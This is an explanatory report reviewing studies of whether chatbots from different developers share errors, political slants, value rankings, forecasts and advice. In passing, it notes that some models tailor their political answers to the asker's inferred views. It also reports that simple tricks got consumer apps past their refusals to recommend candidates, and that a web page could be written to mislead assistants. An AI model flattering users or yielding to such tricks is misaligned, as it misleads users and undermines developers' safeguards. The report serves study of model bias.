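Nearly all chatbots use a design called the transformer and learn to predict tokens, so they can share weaknesses that come from this design. For example, counting the letters in a word is hard for a model because it receives the word as one or two tokens instead of separate letters. Before special training, the two models in *Beyond Owls* counted correctly about 27% and 10% of the time. The teacher model reached 97.6% after training, so tokens make miscounting likely but not inevitable.

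A more ambitious theory is that good models grow alike because they all describe the same world. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed it in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of a deeper reality. A model represents each word, sentence or picture as a long list of numbers. Under the hypothesis, these representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as models improve, even if the models' designs and training data differ.

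Researchers test whether two models represent items similarly by checking whether both place the same items close together, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains. For example, they can take 1,000 sentences and list each sentence's ten nearest neighbours in both models. Unrelated lists would share about 1% of their entries. The more the lists share, the more alike the models' representations are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but notes that researchers don't agree on what the representations converge to.

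Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models get higher similarity scores even if they have nothing in common. To correct for this, they compared each real score with the scores they got after shuffling the items, so that one model's list for a sentence was no longer matched with the other's list for the same sentence. Most of the convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the overall convergence because of how it handles scores from a model's many layers, and they consider the question open.

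*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random internal values were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The untrained models had learned nothing about the world, so much of the similarity must come from the models' design. Among trained models, representations were most alike on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that some of the similarity may be spurious correlation rather than shared knowledge of the world.

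Kim and colleagues suggest that similar representations could help explain why models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models place two treaties close together in their representations because diplomats signed them in the same city in the same decade. Both models might then give the date of one treaty when asked about the other. The surviving agreement about which items are close together fits this idea, but it is only a correlation until someone shows that altering the representations changes the shared errors.

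Even if the Platonic hypothesis is right, it would mainly explain why models give the same right answers. Models that converge on the truth make fewer mistakes, but the hypothesis gives no reason for their remaining mistakes to match. Yet in Kim and colleagues' data, more accurate models gave matching answers more often when both were wrong, and faulty answer keys can explain only part of that. The rest must have another cause, such as a false belief in the text both models learned from. Models that learn to predict text can converge on an error that most writers make, just as they converge on the truth elsewhere.

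### Reading the same web pages

Many assistants now search the web before they answer. A developer may rent a search index from another company, and even separate search engines tend to rank the same well-known sites highly. As a result, assistants with quite different training can read the same page.

Suppose two assistants read the same page, which is wrong on 10% of questions, and each independently repeats its mistakes 80% of the time. Both are then wrong on 6.4% of questions. If they read different pages with the same error rate and unrelated mistakes, both are wrong on only 0.64%. When they read the same page, their matching citations also look reassuring to a person comparing the answers, but point to one source. Someone could write such a page to mislead the assistants.

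Search can also reduce shared errors. All but one of the models in the Colombian study missed a question about a 2024 court ruling, and any of them might have found the ruling online. The five systems that Jordanov and colleagues tested could all search the web, yet they often disagreed. Without knowing which pages each system read, we can't tell whether they found different evidence or judged the same evidence differently.

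Retrieving the same pages is the easiest cause to test. A researcher could ask several assistants the same questions without search, with search, and with an identical set of pages given to each. If their shared errors rise when they receive identical pages, the pages are responsible for the increase.

### How to separate the causes

To test the effect of pretraining, researchers need models trained from scratch that differ in only one respect. Tang and colleagues used some models of this kind, which differ only in their starting values, the order of the training text or the collection of text. Researchers could give these models the same questions and see which difference lowers the error correlation most, after adjusting for accuracy. If models trained on entirely separate documents still chose the same wrong answers, shared documents could not be the reason, though common beliefs or similar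 designs could be.

Such models are small and may fail for simpler reasons than a commercial chatbot. Training large models repeatedly costs too much for most researchers. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) proposes running several experiments within a single training run. For example, a researcher could remove the documents that repeat one myth, add copies of the documents that repeat another, and check which myths the model learns.

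Testing the effect of post-training requires a different experiment. Researchers could take base models from two developers, A and B, and train each separately on two sets of post-training data, 1 and 2, producing models A1, A2, B1 and B2. If A1 shares more errors with A2 than with B1, the shared errors depend more on the base model. If A1 shares more with B1, they depend more on the post-training data. To test distillation, researchers could train one copy of a base model on answers from a rival's model and another on answers written by people, then compare how many errors each shares with the rival's model.

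These experiments can show what can cause shared errors, but not what caused them in the chatbots a minister uses. Finding that out requires information that developers mostly keep private. Desai and colleagues note that outsiders can't search the pretraining text of leading models. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) reports a similar problem with models that forecast series of numbers. One model did slightly better on Wikipedia traffic, which its training data covered, but the study could not show that this was the reason. According to the paper, researchers would have to compare several models on material that each had or hadn't trained on, and most developers don't disclose enough for that.

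Developers could let researchers check whether and when particular passages were in their training text, without publishing the text. They could also name the base model, any other companies' models that they used as judges or whose answers they trained on, the contractors and public ratings they used, the benchmarks they used to choose between versions, and the search index behind the assistant. Rating instructions may be commercially sensitive, but an auditor could compare two developers' instructions in confidence. For a customer, the most useful facts would be the base model and which other models' answers were used in training. These might explain why the Google and Writer models in Kim and colleagues' data gave the same wrong answer almost every time.

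## Do models from different developers share political and moral slants?

A question such as whether a country should keep the death penalty has no answer key, so researchers can't count shared errors on it as they would on an exam. To measure slant, they have to compare models with something else, such as the views of voters, and the result depends partly on which comparison they choose.

### How researchers measure slant

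The oldest method is to give a model a political questionnaire written for people. In 2024 David Rozado tried this on 24 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. According to AllSides' *A.I. IS left-wing and biased against conservatives, study confirms* (2024), all of them gave mostly "Progressive", "Democratic" and "Green" answers.

Questionnaires force a choice between fixed answers, and small changes in wording can change that choice. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight models from Google and Alibaba the Political Compass Test, which scores people on an economic and a social scale, using 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other details. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the scores. In *When Counterbalancing Hides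 the Bias* (2026), translating 18 dilemmas from Korean into English reversed two to six of a model's choices. Answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that six left-leaning models gave much more Republican answers when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican.

Few people use chatbots to fill in questionnaires, so some researchers instead have people of different parties rate models' ordinary written answers. This is closer to real use, but it measures perceived slant, and readers can see a true statement as slanted or a false one as balanced. An AI judge is cheaper than thousands of paid raters, but Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that such judges often disagree with the American public about what is slanted.

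Another approach is to make matching requests about opposite sides, such as asking a model to criticise Obama and then Reagan, and check whether it helps equally with both. The weakness is that the requests may not be comparable, since a fair critic would treat two politicians differently if one had had more scandals.

Researchers can also compare a model's answers with those of survey respondents. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans agree with a statement, and a model agrees 90% of the time. The model is 20 points from the Democrats and 60 from the Republicans, so it counts as closer to the Democrats, although it is more extreme than either group. Averaging over many topics can hide such extremes. For example, a model that favoured very high taxes and very harsh prison sentences could score as a moderate. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically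 inconsistent* compared 31 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and found that the models' overall lean was small because their extreme views offset each other.

### The lean that most models share

Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes the largest study based on people's ratings, by Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. On 18 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in all eight companies' models and Democrats in seven, so the result doesn't just reflect raters' own politics.

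The slant varied a lot between companies. OpenAI's models had the strongest left-leaning slant, four times that of Google's, and models from Musk's company, xAI, came second. Raters' scores for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. When the researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025, people saw every major model except Google's Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and xAI's Grok had become the most left-leaning of all.

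The Washington Post reused the questions in June 2026, asking newer models for answers of at most 30 words. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. DeepSeek's model was nearly as one-sided, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* adds that Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides in 57% of cases and only the left-leaning side in the other 43%.

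OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* argues that almost nobody asks for 30-word answers in simple language. Such a short limit leaves little room for a second argument, so the Post's percentages may overstate how one-sided these models are in normal use. But Gemini fit both sides into 30 words, so the limit can't be the only reason the models differed.

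Survey comparisons also find a common lean, and a more uniform one. Törnberg and Schimmel compared six models from five developers with respondents to 1,540 American survey questions. Each model was closer to Democrats on 57% to 63% of all the questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 that divided the parties most. The Economist tested 25 models on the World Values Survey. *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post that quotes the magazine's article at length, describes most of the models as more secular and keener on personal freedom than the Western democracies they most resemble. On questions from a survey of American voters, they were much closer to Biden voters than to Trump voters.

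*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested for slant in longer texts. Eleven models from nine developers wrote for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages, and an AI judge compared 12,318 pairs of these texts. The judge rated 14.5% of the pairs uneven overall, and between 25% and 40% on gender, immigration and climate change. In uneven pairs, it rated the text in favour as better 11.5 times as often as the text against, and the imbalance was in the same direction for all 11 models. Using stricter or more lenient judges changed the overall share of uneven pairs but not which topics had the highest shares.

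This lean is not purely left-wing, because the "for" side also included support for defence operations and security measures. Models may just be better at arguing for things than against them. But on the three worst topics, the "for" side meant supporting gender policies, migration and environmental policies, which are left-wing causes in most Western countries.

### When owners change a model's politics

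Musk has said for years that he wants Grok to be less "woke", but its answers have been slow to change. In the Post's test, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still gave purely left-leaning ones more often. Gab, a right-wing social network, had even less success with Arya, which it says it built on "conservative principles". Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned its left-leaning slant from the same data as other chatbots, or from their answers.

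The gap was much larger by October 2026. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 American midterm races, and told them to name one candidate. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT the Democrat in 97%. The two models agreed on fewer than one race in ten. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

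Much of Grok's preference seems to come from the web sources it retrieves. It consulted a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers and Musk's social network, X, for 41%. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. The researchers also noticed that some of Grok's requests contained extra instructions that users couldn't see.

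Convovo ran its test through the channel that software developers use. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer, and OpenAI said the test did not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. However, Parikh said simple tricks got the apps to give largely the same recommendations, according to *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026).

Anyone who knows each candidate's party can predict both models' answers, so the answers reveal very little about the candidates. A voter who consulted both models would notice a conflict, but models with opposite fixed slants would disagree constantly even if neither had evaluated the candidates.

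Developers can also train a model to treat the left and the right alike. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote matching requests about left-wing and right-wing subjects and scored models on whether they answered both with equal balance and equally full help. The models from OpenAI, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek all averaged between 56% and 57.2%. Two versions of Grok differed much more, scoring 67.5% and 48.4%.

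The researchers then retrained a small Qwen model on about 1,000 requests, rewarding it for useful answers that fell midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. Its score rose from 36.3% to 78.3%, higher than any of the commercial models. So a model's political slant isn't fixed by its pretraining text. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the examples and judged the answers during training, which means the Qwen model learned Gemini's standard of balance. If several developers used the same judge, their models could become more neutral and more alike.

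### Countries and languages

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked a range of models to describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations and analysed the moral judgements in the descriptions. Models from different regions judged the figures differently. American models also differed among themselves on progressive values, and Chinese models made for the domestic market differed from those made for international use.

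The clearest national differences concern subjects on which a government enforces a position. In The Economist's test, DeepSeek strongly rejected Taiwan's independence, while the American models' answers were spread across the scale. A minister who asked both an American and a Chinese model for advice on Taiwan would at least learn that the question is contested.

On most other subjects, a developer's country is a poor predictor of its models' slant. DeepSeek's model was almost as left-leaning as OpenAI's in the Post's test. It flatly disagreed that the very rich usually deserve their success, while Grok mostly agreed, ChatGPT partly agreed and Claude partly disagreed. But DeepSeek V3.2 was the only socially conservative model in The Economist's voter survey. *Godless Hippies*, an investor's commentary on the magazine's chart of values, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 have nearly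 identical positions on the chart, while two DeepSeek models are at opposite ends of its traditional-to-secular scale.

European evidence is thinner. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers led by Chalmers University of Technology had six models write 148,000 texts about 107 Swedish political issues, using 77 kinds of task. The university's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Mistral usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. Kristersson's two services, ChatGPT and Le Chat, run on GPT and Mistral models, so the French service may not have given him a very different outlook on Swedish politics from the American one.

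The language of a question can affect the political slant of the answer more than which developer built the model. The Economist describes a study in which Hannah Waight and colleagues put politically charged questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less free a country's media, the more the answers in its language favoured its government compared with answers in English. Waight and colleagues attribute this to state-controlled news in the models' training text.

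Web search can have a similar effect. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026), which covers seven AI systems, found that 16.7% of the systems' news citations were to state-controlled media when the question was in a country's own language, compared with 6.0% in English. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English.

Amayuelas and colleagues measured how much language matters relative to the choice of model. For each model, language and topic, they collected ten texts in favour, ten against and ten written in response to a neutral request. They then located the neutral texts on a line between the other two groups. Their results imply that the position of a neutral text varied for these reasons:

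| Source of variation | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between requests on the same topic, to the same model, in the same language | 88% |
| Language, including its interaction with topic | 7.4% |
| Topic | 3.1% |
| Everything related to the choice of model | 1.4% |

The language pattern was also similar across models. The average of ten models predicted the eleventh's pattern with a correlation of 0.61, or about 0.9 after correcting for sampling noise. A user who switches to another developer's model but keeps asking in Thai will therefore get much the same shift relative to English. Some of this similarity may come from the translation, since every model received the same translated phrases. Swapping synonyms within a language moved the neutral texts by 0.163 units on average, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model.

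The small figure for the choice of model doesn't prove that the models have the same politics, because the study measures each model's neutral text against that model's own arguments for and against. Two models can get the same score even if one model's arguments on both sides are well to the left of the other's.

### How models weigh people and values

Models agree even more closely about values in everyday life. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, five American and five Chinese, on 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit about matters such as careers, money and family. Each question offered four actions that expressed different values, such as security, tradition or kindness. For every pair of models, the rates at which they chose each of ten values had a correlation of 0.99 or higher. Among 47 Americans who answered a sample of the questions, correlations between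 pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

Models' value profiles are more alike than people's, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. Each person answered only about 107 questions, so someone choosing at random would pick each value about 11 times, give or take 3, and chance alone would make people's profiles differ. Chance has less effect on the models' profiles because they answered thousands of questions. Models with matching profiles can also make different choices, since two models can favour kindness equally often but in different dilemmas.

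The models' profiles also had a correlation of 0.99 with the average of the 47 people, which suggests that each model's priorities are close to those of an average person. Someone who consults a second model therefore probably won't get the unusual priorities that a second human adviser might have. Value Compass, a project that evaluates models' values, likewise found that most models rank values in the order common across human cultures, with small differences such as a stronger preference for conformity in DeepSeek-V3.

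Some shared moral leanings are slight. In *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026), seven models from four developers each sided with the woman in between 51.8% and 54.6% of conflicts between a man and a woman.

Other results look much more alarming. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries. They used the choices to calculate how many lives in one group a model would trade for one life in another. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* recounts that GPT-4o valued Nigerian lives roughly 20 times as much as American ones, and reports a blogger's later tests with a similar method. In those tests, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 all valued most racial groups about equally but white people far less, in nearly the same pattern. Grok 4 Fast was the only model that treated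 people roughly equally by race and sex.

These ratios are easy to misread. Suppose a model's preference for saving N people from a group is a + b ln N, where a is its liking for the group and b is how much it cares about numbers. Setting the values for two groups equal gives:

**exchange rate = e^((a₁ − a₂)/b)**

If the difference in liking is 0.3 and b is 0.3, one life in the favoured group is worth 2.7 in the other. If b is only 0.1, the same difference gives a ratio of 20. An extreme ratio can therefore result from a low b, meaning that the model gave little weight to the number of lives, rather than from a strong preference for one group.

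The results are also less uniform than the resemblance between GPT-5 and DeepSeek suggests. Before its retraining, the Qwen model in Phan and colleagues' study valued every non-white group less than white people, the reverse of what the blogger found for most models. The retraining moved all the groups closer to equality, although it did not target how the model values lives. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a single model ranks countries differently depending on the setting it works in, which casts doubt on whether a model has one stable set of exchange rates.

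### Why a shared slant is hard to notice

Imagine that one could place each model's answers on a scale from left to right. Model 1's position is c + d₁ and model 2's is c + d₂, where c is the lean they share and d₁ and d₂ are their individual leans. Someone who compares the two models sees the difference:

**(c + d₁) − (c + d₂) = d₁ − d₂**

Comparing models only with each other does not reveal a lean they all share, however large it is. Suppose that on a political scale the average voter is at 0 and three models are at −6, −5 and −4. A user who consults all three will see mild disagreement around −5 and may take −5 for the centre. If a fourth model is at +3, the user may think it is the biased one, although it is closer to the average voter than the other three are.

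Models from different developers can also share omissions. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models balanced sets of news articles to summarise. Qwen models produced the most left-leaning content, and Llama models leaned moderately to the right. But all the models under-represented the political centre, which made up between 4% and 22% of their output. A minister who compared a Qwen summary with a Llama one would notice the opposite slants and might think the two together covered the whole range of opinion, when both had left out most of the centre.

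Detecting a slant that all the models share requires comparing them with an outside source, such as a survey of voters or an adviser who reads other material. Finding such a slant doesn't show that the models are wrong. If they all oppose the death penalty, their training text may have contained the same one-sided material or the same good arguments. Nobody can weigh the models' agreement as evidence on a question of values, because that requires counting how often they agree when right and when wrong, and the two sides would never accept the same count.

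### The dispute over a neutral baseline

If the average voter is the baseline, the same answer can be left-wing in the United States and centrist in Sweden. The Post's test counted single-payer health care as a left-leaning position, while in Sweden tax-funded health care has support across the political spectrum. Most Americans support the death penalty, which every country in the European Union has abolished. These differences may partly explain why GPT looks so slanted in American tests and so moderate in the Swedish one.

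Hall proposes having representative samples of the public rate models' answers for slant. In a study by Hall, Westwood and Grimmer, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher when they saw them as unslanted, and instructing a model to be neutral made its answers seem less biased. But Hall calls neutrality "not a panacea", because it can reinforce the status quo and because some questions have correct answers. In 2024, for example, Gemini declined to say whether Hitler or Musk's tweets had done more harm to society. In the Post's test, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer territory for resources.

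Ceren Budak, a researcher at the University of Michigan, told the Post that neutrality is "only one of the values that we actually care about". She worries more about harm to vulnerable people. Many scholars go further and consider neutrality impossible, since giving both sides equal space is itself a political choice that tends to help the stronger side.

Models also disagree on moral questions unrelated to party politics. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) asked models how much compensation people in different countries should get for an hour's delay. Paying everyone the same ignores differences in wages and prices, while paying by local wages values poor people's time less. The models' answers varied, and the study takes no position on which is fair.

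Rozado argues in the Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that every model should be accurate about facts and neutral between lawful views. Rozado fears that if models had openly different politics, people would choose the ones that confirmed what they already believed. Hall sees the same danger but also an advantage, because no single company would then dictate values to everyone.

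People who consult several models at once read the opposing answers instead of picking a favourite, so models with openly different slants would be more useful to them than models that had all learned the same idea of the political or moral middle.

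## Do they give the same forecasts and the same advice on open questions?

Forecasts, unlike political opinions, can be checked once the events have happened. Spiro's study found that models and people on the forecasting site Metaculus had similar biases before ChatGPT's release. Spiro also used the site to measure how often models' forecasts are wrong on the same questions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each read 568 questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025, along with some background, and had to reply to each with only a number, the probability of "yes".

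Spiro scored each outcome as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a 70% forecast of an event that didn't happen has an error of +0.7. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between models. Spiro calls the three models "a single oracle with noise" and estimates that they are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters, while Kish's formula gives 1.2.

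Some of the answers may have been in the models' training text. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were right and gave a probability above 95% or below 5%. Without those questions, the correlation rose only slightly, to 0.78.

### Why good forecasters' errors also correlate

Spiro's measure would give a high correlation even for forecasters who share no bias. Suppose two perfect weather forecasters both know that the chance of rain is 70%. If it rains, both have an error of −0.3, and if it stays dry, both have an error of +0.7. Their errors match every day, whatever the chance of rain, so the correlation over many days is 1.

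Even forecasters who know nothing make correlated errors, because the same outcome enters both forecasters' errors. Suppose two people each independently pick a random number between 0% and 100% for every question, and half the questions resolve as yes. Each person's picks have a variance of 1/12, and the outcome has a variance of 1/4. The correlation between their errors is therefore (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12), or 0.75, almost as high as the 0.77 that Spiro found.

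Spiro's accuracy figures make it possible to estimate how much of the correlation comes from the shared outcomes. The Brier score is the average of the squared errors, so lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The models scored between 0.161 and 0.183, while the Metaculus crowd scored 0.084. Suppose the crowd's forecasts were as good as anyone's could be, so that its remaining error was pure unpredictability, and that each model's forecast was the crowd's plus unrelated mistakes of its own. The models' errors would then have this correlation:

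**expected correlation = 0.084 / variance of a model's errors**

For two models with different variances, the denominator is the square root of the product of those variances. The variance of a model's errors is its Brier score minus the square of its average error, and is about 0.16 for these models. The last column below estimates how strongly the models' departures from the crowd's forecasts correlate, which is a better test of whether the models share mistakes.

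| Pair of models | Error correlation | Expected from shared outcomes alone | Estimated correlation of departures from the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

So the outcomes could account for about two-thirds of the correlation, but the models still seem to differ from the crowd in similar ways. The average correlation between those differences is about 0.52, so three models give about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. This is a rough estimate. If the crowd could have done better, less of the error was unavoidable, and the models share more mistakes than the table suggests. Spiro's data contain both sets of forecasts, so anyone with access to them could calculate the last column directly.

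Spiro also compares the 0.77 with human forecasters, whose errors are said to have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, and cites work by Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick. The figures aren't directly comparable, because *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) uses people's estimates of quantities such as distances, prices and temperatures, and economists' numerical forecasts, rather than probabilities for yes/no questions. When people guess a distance, no unpredictable event pushes all their errors the same way. On Spiro's questions, the shared outcomes alone would give two people whose errors varied as much as Claude's a correlation of about 0.54.

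The economists are a closer comparison, because a surprise recession makes them all wrong together. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) model these shared errors by assuming that every pair of economists has the same error correlation, and examine how the benefit of adding another forecaster shrinks as the panel grows. To find out whether people are more independent than models, researchers would have to compare individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions.

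### A shared lean towards "yes"

All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 percentage points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini, so their average was 11 points too high. As with the shared bias in the railway estimates, the error correlation doesn't show this bias and averaging the models doesn't remove it. It was largest on technology questions, where the models were 25 points too high on average.

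Ignorance may explain some of the lean. If only 40% of questions resolve as yes, a forecaster who knows nothing and always says 50% will be 10 points too high on average. Spiro's results partly fit this explanation, since events that the models gave about a 50% chance happened less than half the time. Whatever the cause, a minister who asks three chatbots whether a new computer system will be ready by June may get three forecasts that are too optimistic.

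### Forecasts from stronger models

Spiro tested models that are now old and did not let them reason in writing. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting company Mantic tested newer models on 113 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament. One question was whether Greenland's government would set a date for an independence referendum by July 2025. The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open OpenAI model that they had trained further on forecasting.

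They compared the models' forecasts rather than their errors, so a surprising outcome could not make two models look alike. Their measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical forecasts, about 0.006 for forecasts of 60% and 70%, and 0.37 for forecasts of 10% and 90%. GPT-5 and Kimi made forecasts similar to Gemini's. The forecasts from Grok and the specially trained model differed more from Gemini's, though they were about as accurate as the others.

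Aitchison and colleagues then looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among the models. They scored the results on a scale where always saying 50% gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini from the best combination lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because other models could take its place. Excluding Grok lowered it by 1.7 points, although Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own.

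These results suggest that the choice of second developer matters. Someone who had already asked Gemini would have learned more from Grok than from GPT-5. But with only 113 questions and no estimate of the uncertainty, the exact figures could easily change in another tournament. Similar forecasts also don't necessarily reflect shared errors, since two excellent forecasters will be close together because both are right. And the researchers collected the background material in advance and put it in the models' instructions, which may have made the forecasts more alike than if each model had done its own research.

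### Fifty metaphors for time

Many requests for advice have no outcome to check the answer against, and a second adviser is valuable for the ideas the first one missed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 real requests that have many good answers, such as brainstorming ideas or writing a slogan. They had each model respond 50 times to each of 100 of these requests, and reported detailed results for 25 models.

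To compare the answers, the researchers used another model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which has a maximum of 1. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers to the same request from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. A single model's 50 answers to one request were even more alike, averaging above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

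Sometimes even the wording matched. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time. They plotted all the answers and saw two clusters, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are the wrong comparison. Two descriptions of phone cases will have more in common with each other than with a recipe, even if they contain different ideas. So Schaeffer and colleagues measured the similarity between pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang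 and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

A score of 0.71, the lowest that Jiang and colleagues found between models from different developers, is therefore about what one would expect from two models with different ideas. The score of 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o is harder to explain that way. Some convergence also remained in the data as a whole, since pairs of answers to the same request in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

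Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To avoid relying on embeddings, they had Claude Fable 5 label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares total more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. In the data they had from the original study, 90.2% of answers used a river and only 3.3% used weaving.

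So the answers do not form two clusters, but one answer does dominate. Among the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river, so two drawn at random would both use a river 72% of the time. Time is an unusually bad case, though, because answers about it were among the least varied for the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which also included love, food and the internet.

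Neither study asked people, who might also compare time to a river most often. PsyPost reports that Emily Wenger of Duke University and a colleague gave creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people, and found that the models' answers resembled each other more than the people's did. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* found the same in nearly every language it covered. Models therefore probably give a narrower range of answers than people do, even if Jiang and colleagues' threshold exaggerated how narrow it is.

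A narrow range can also limit people who use only one model. Duke University describes an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which writers with help from GPT-4 produced stories that were more creative, but more alike, than those of writers working alone.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the instructions reliably made models' answers more varied. A user can therefore get some of the ideas a model left out by changing the instructions, without paying for a second model.

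### When everyone gets the same recommendation

Models from different companies often give the same advice on everyday questions. Cody Collier put such questions to 65 models from 30 companies and recorded 127,918 answers. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) reports the results. The models recommended Viktor Frankl's *Man's Search for Meaning* 73% of the time when asked for a life-changing book, and computer science in 90% of answers about what to study. When asked where to put $10,000, they chose an index fund, which holds shares in a whole market, in 98% of the answers that named anything.

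Collier also told the models to avoid the obvious answer, but they mostly converged on the same second choice. Including specific details about the person asking, or giving the model a random number to choose with, changed the answers more. Neely adds that someone else's recount of the published data gave slightly different figures but the same pattern.

Collier's test queried the models through the developer API, with no standing instructions and no memory of earlier conversations. Real customers' conversations often include both, along with a description of their problem. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Financial Advice* that the advice people get depends on what they ask and on their circumstances as well as on the model, so they had a representative sample of adults write their own requests for financial advice to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Collier's uniform questions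 remove most of that variation. The test therefore shows what models recommend when given no information about the person, and probably overstates how often two real customers would get the same advice.

A recommendation that all the models share can also be good advice. Gupta (2026) notes in *Your Portfolio on AI* that finance professors have spent decades trying to persuade the public to buy index funds instead of picking shares, with little success. If 65 competent human advisers knew only that someone had $10,000, most of them might recommend the same thing. That advice would usually be wrong for someone with high-interest credit card debt, who should pay it off first, but a good adviser would need to know about the debt to say so.

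Computer science is different because it can't be the best choice for nine students in ten, however good it is on average. If many students follow the same advice, they also end up competing for the same jobs. Companies have a similar problem. Neely warns that competitors who ask the same few models will get the same risks and recommended moves, and suggests that boards ask which parts of a strategy paper a rival could not have generated that morning.

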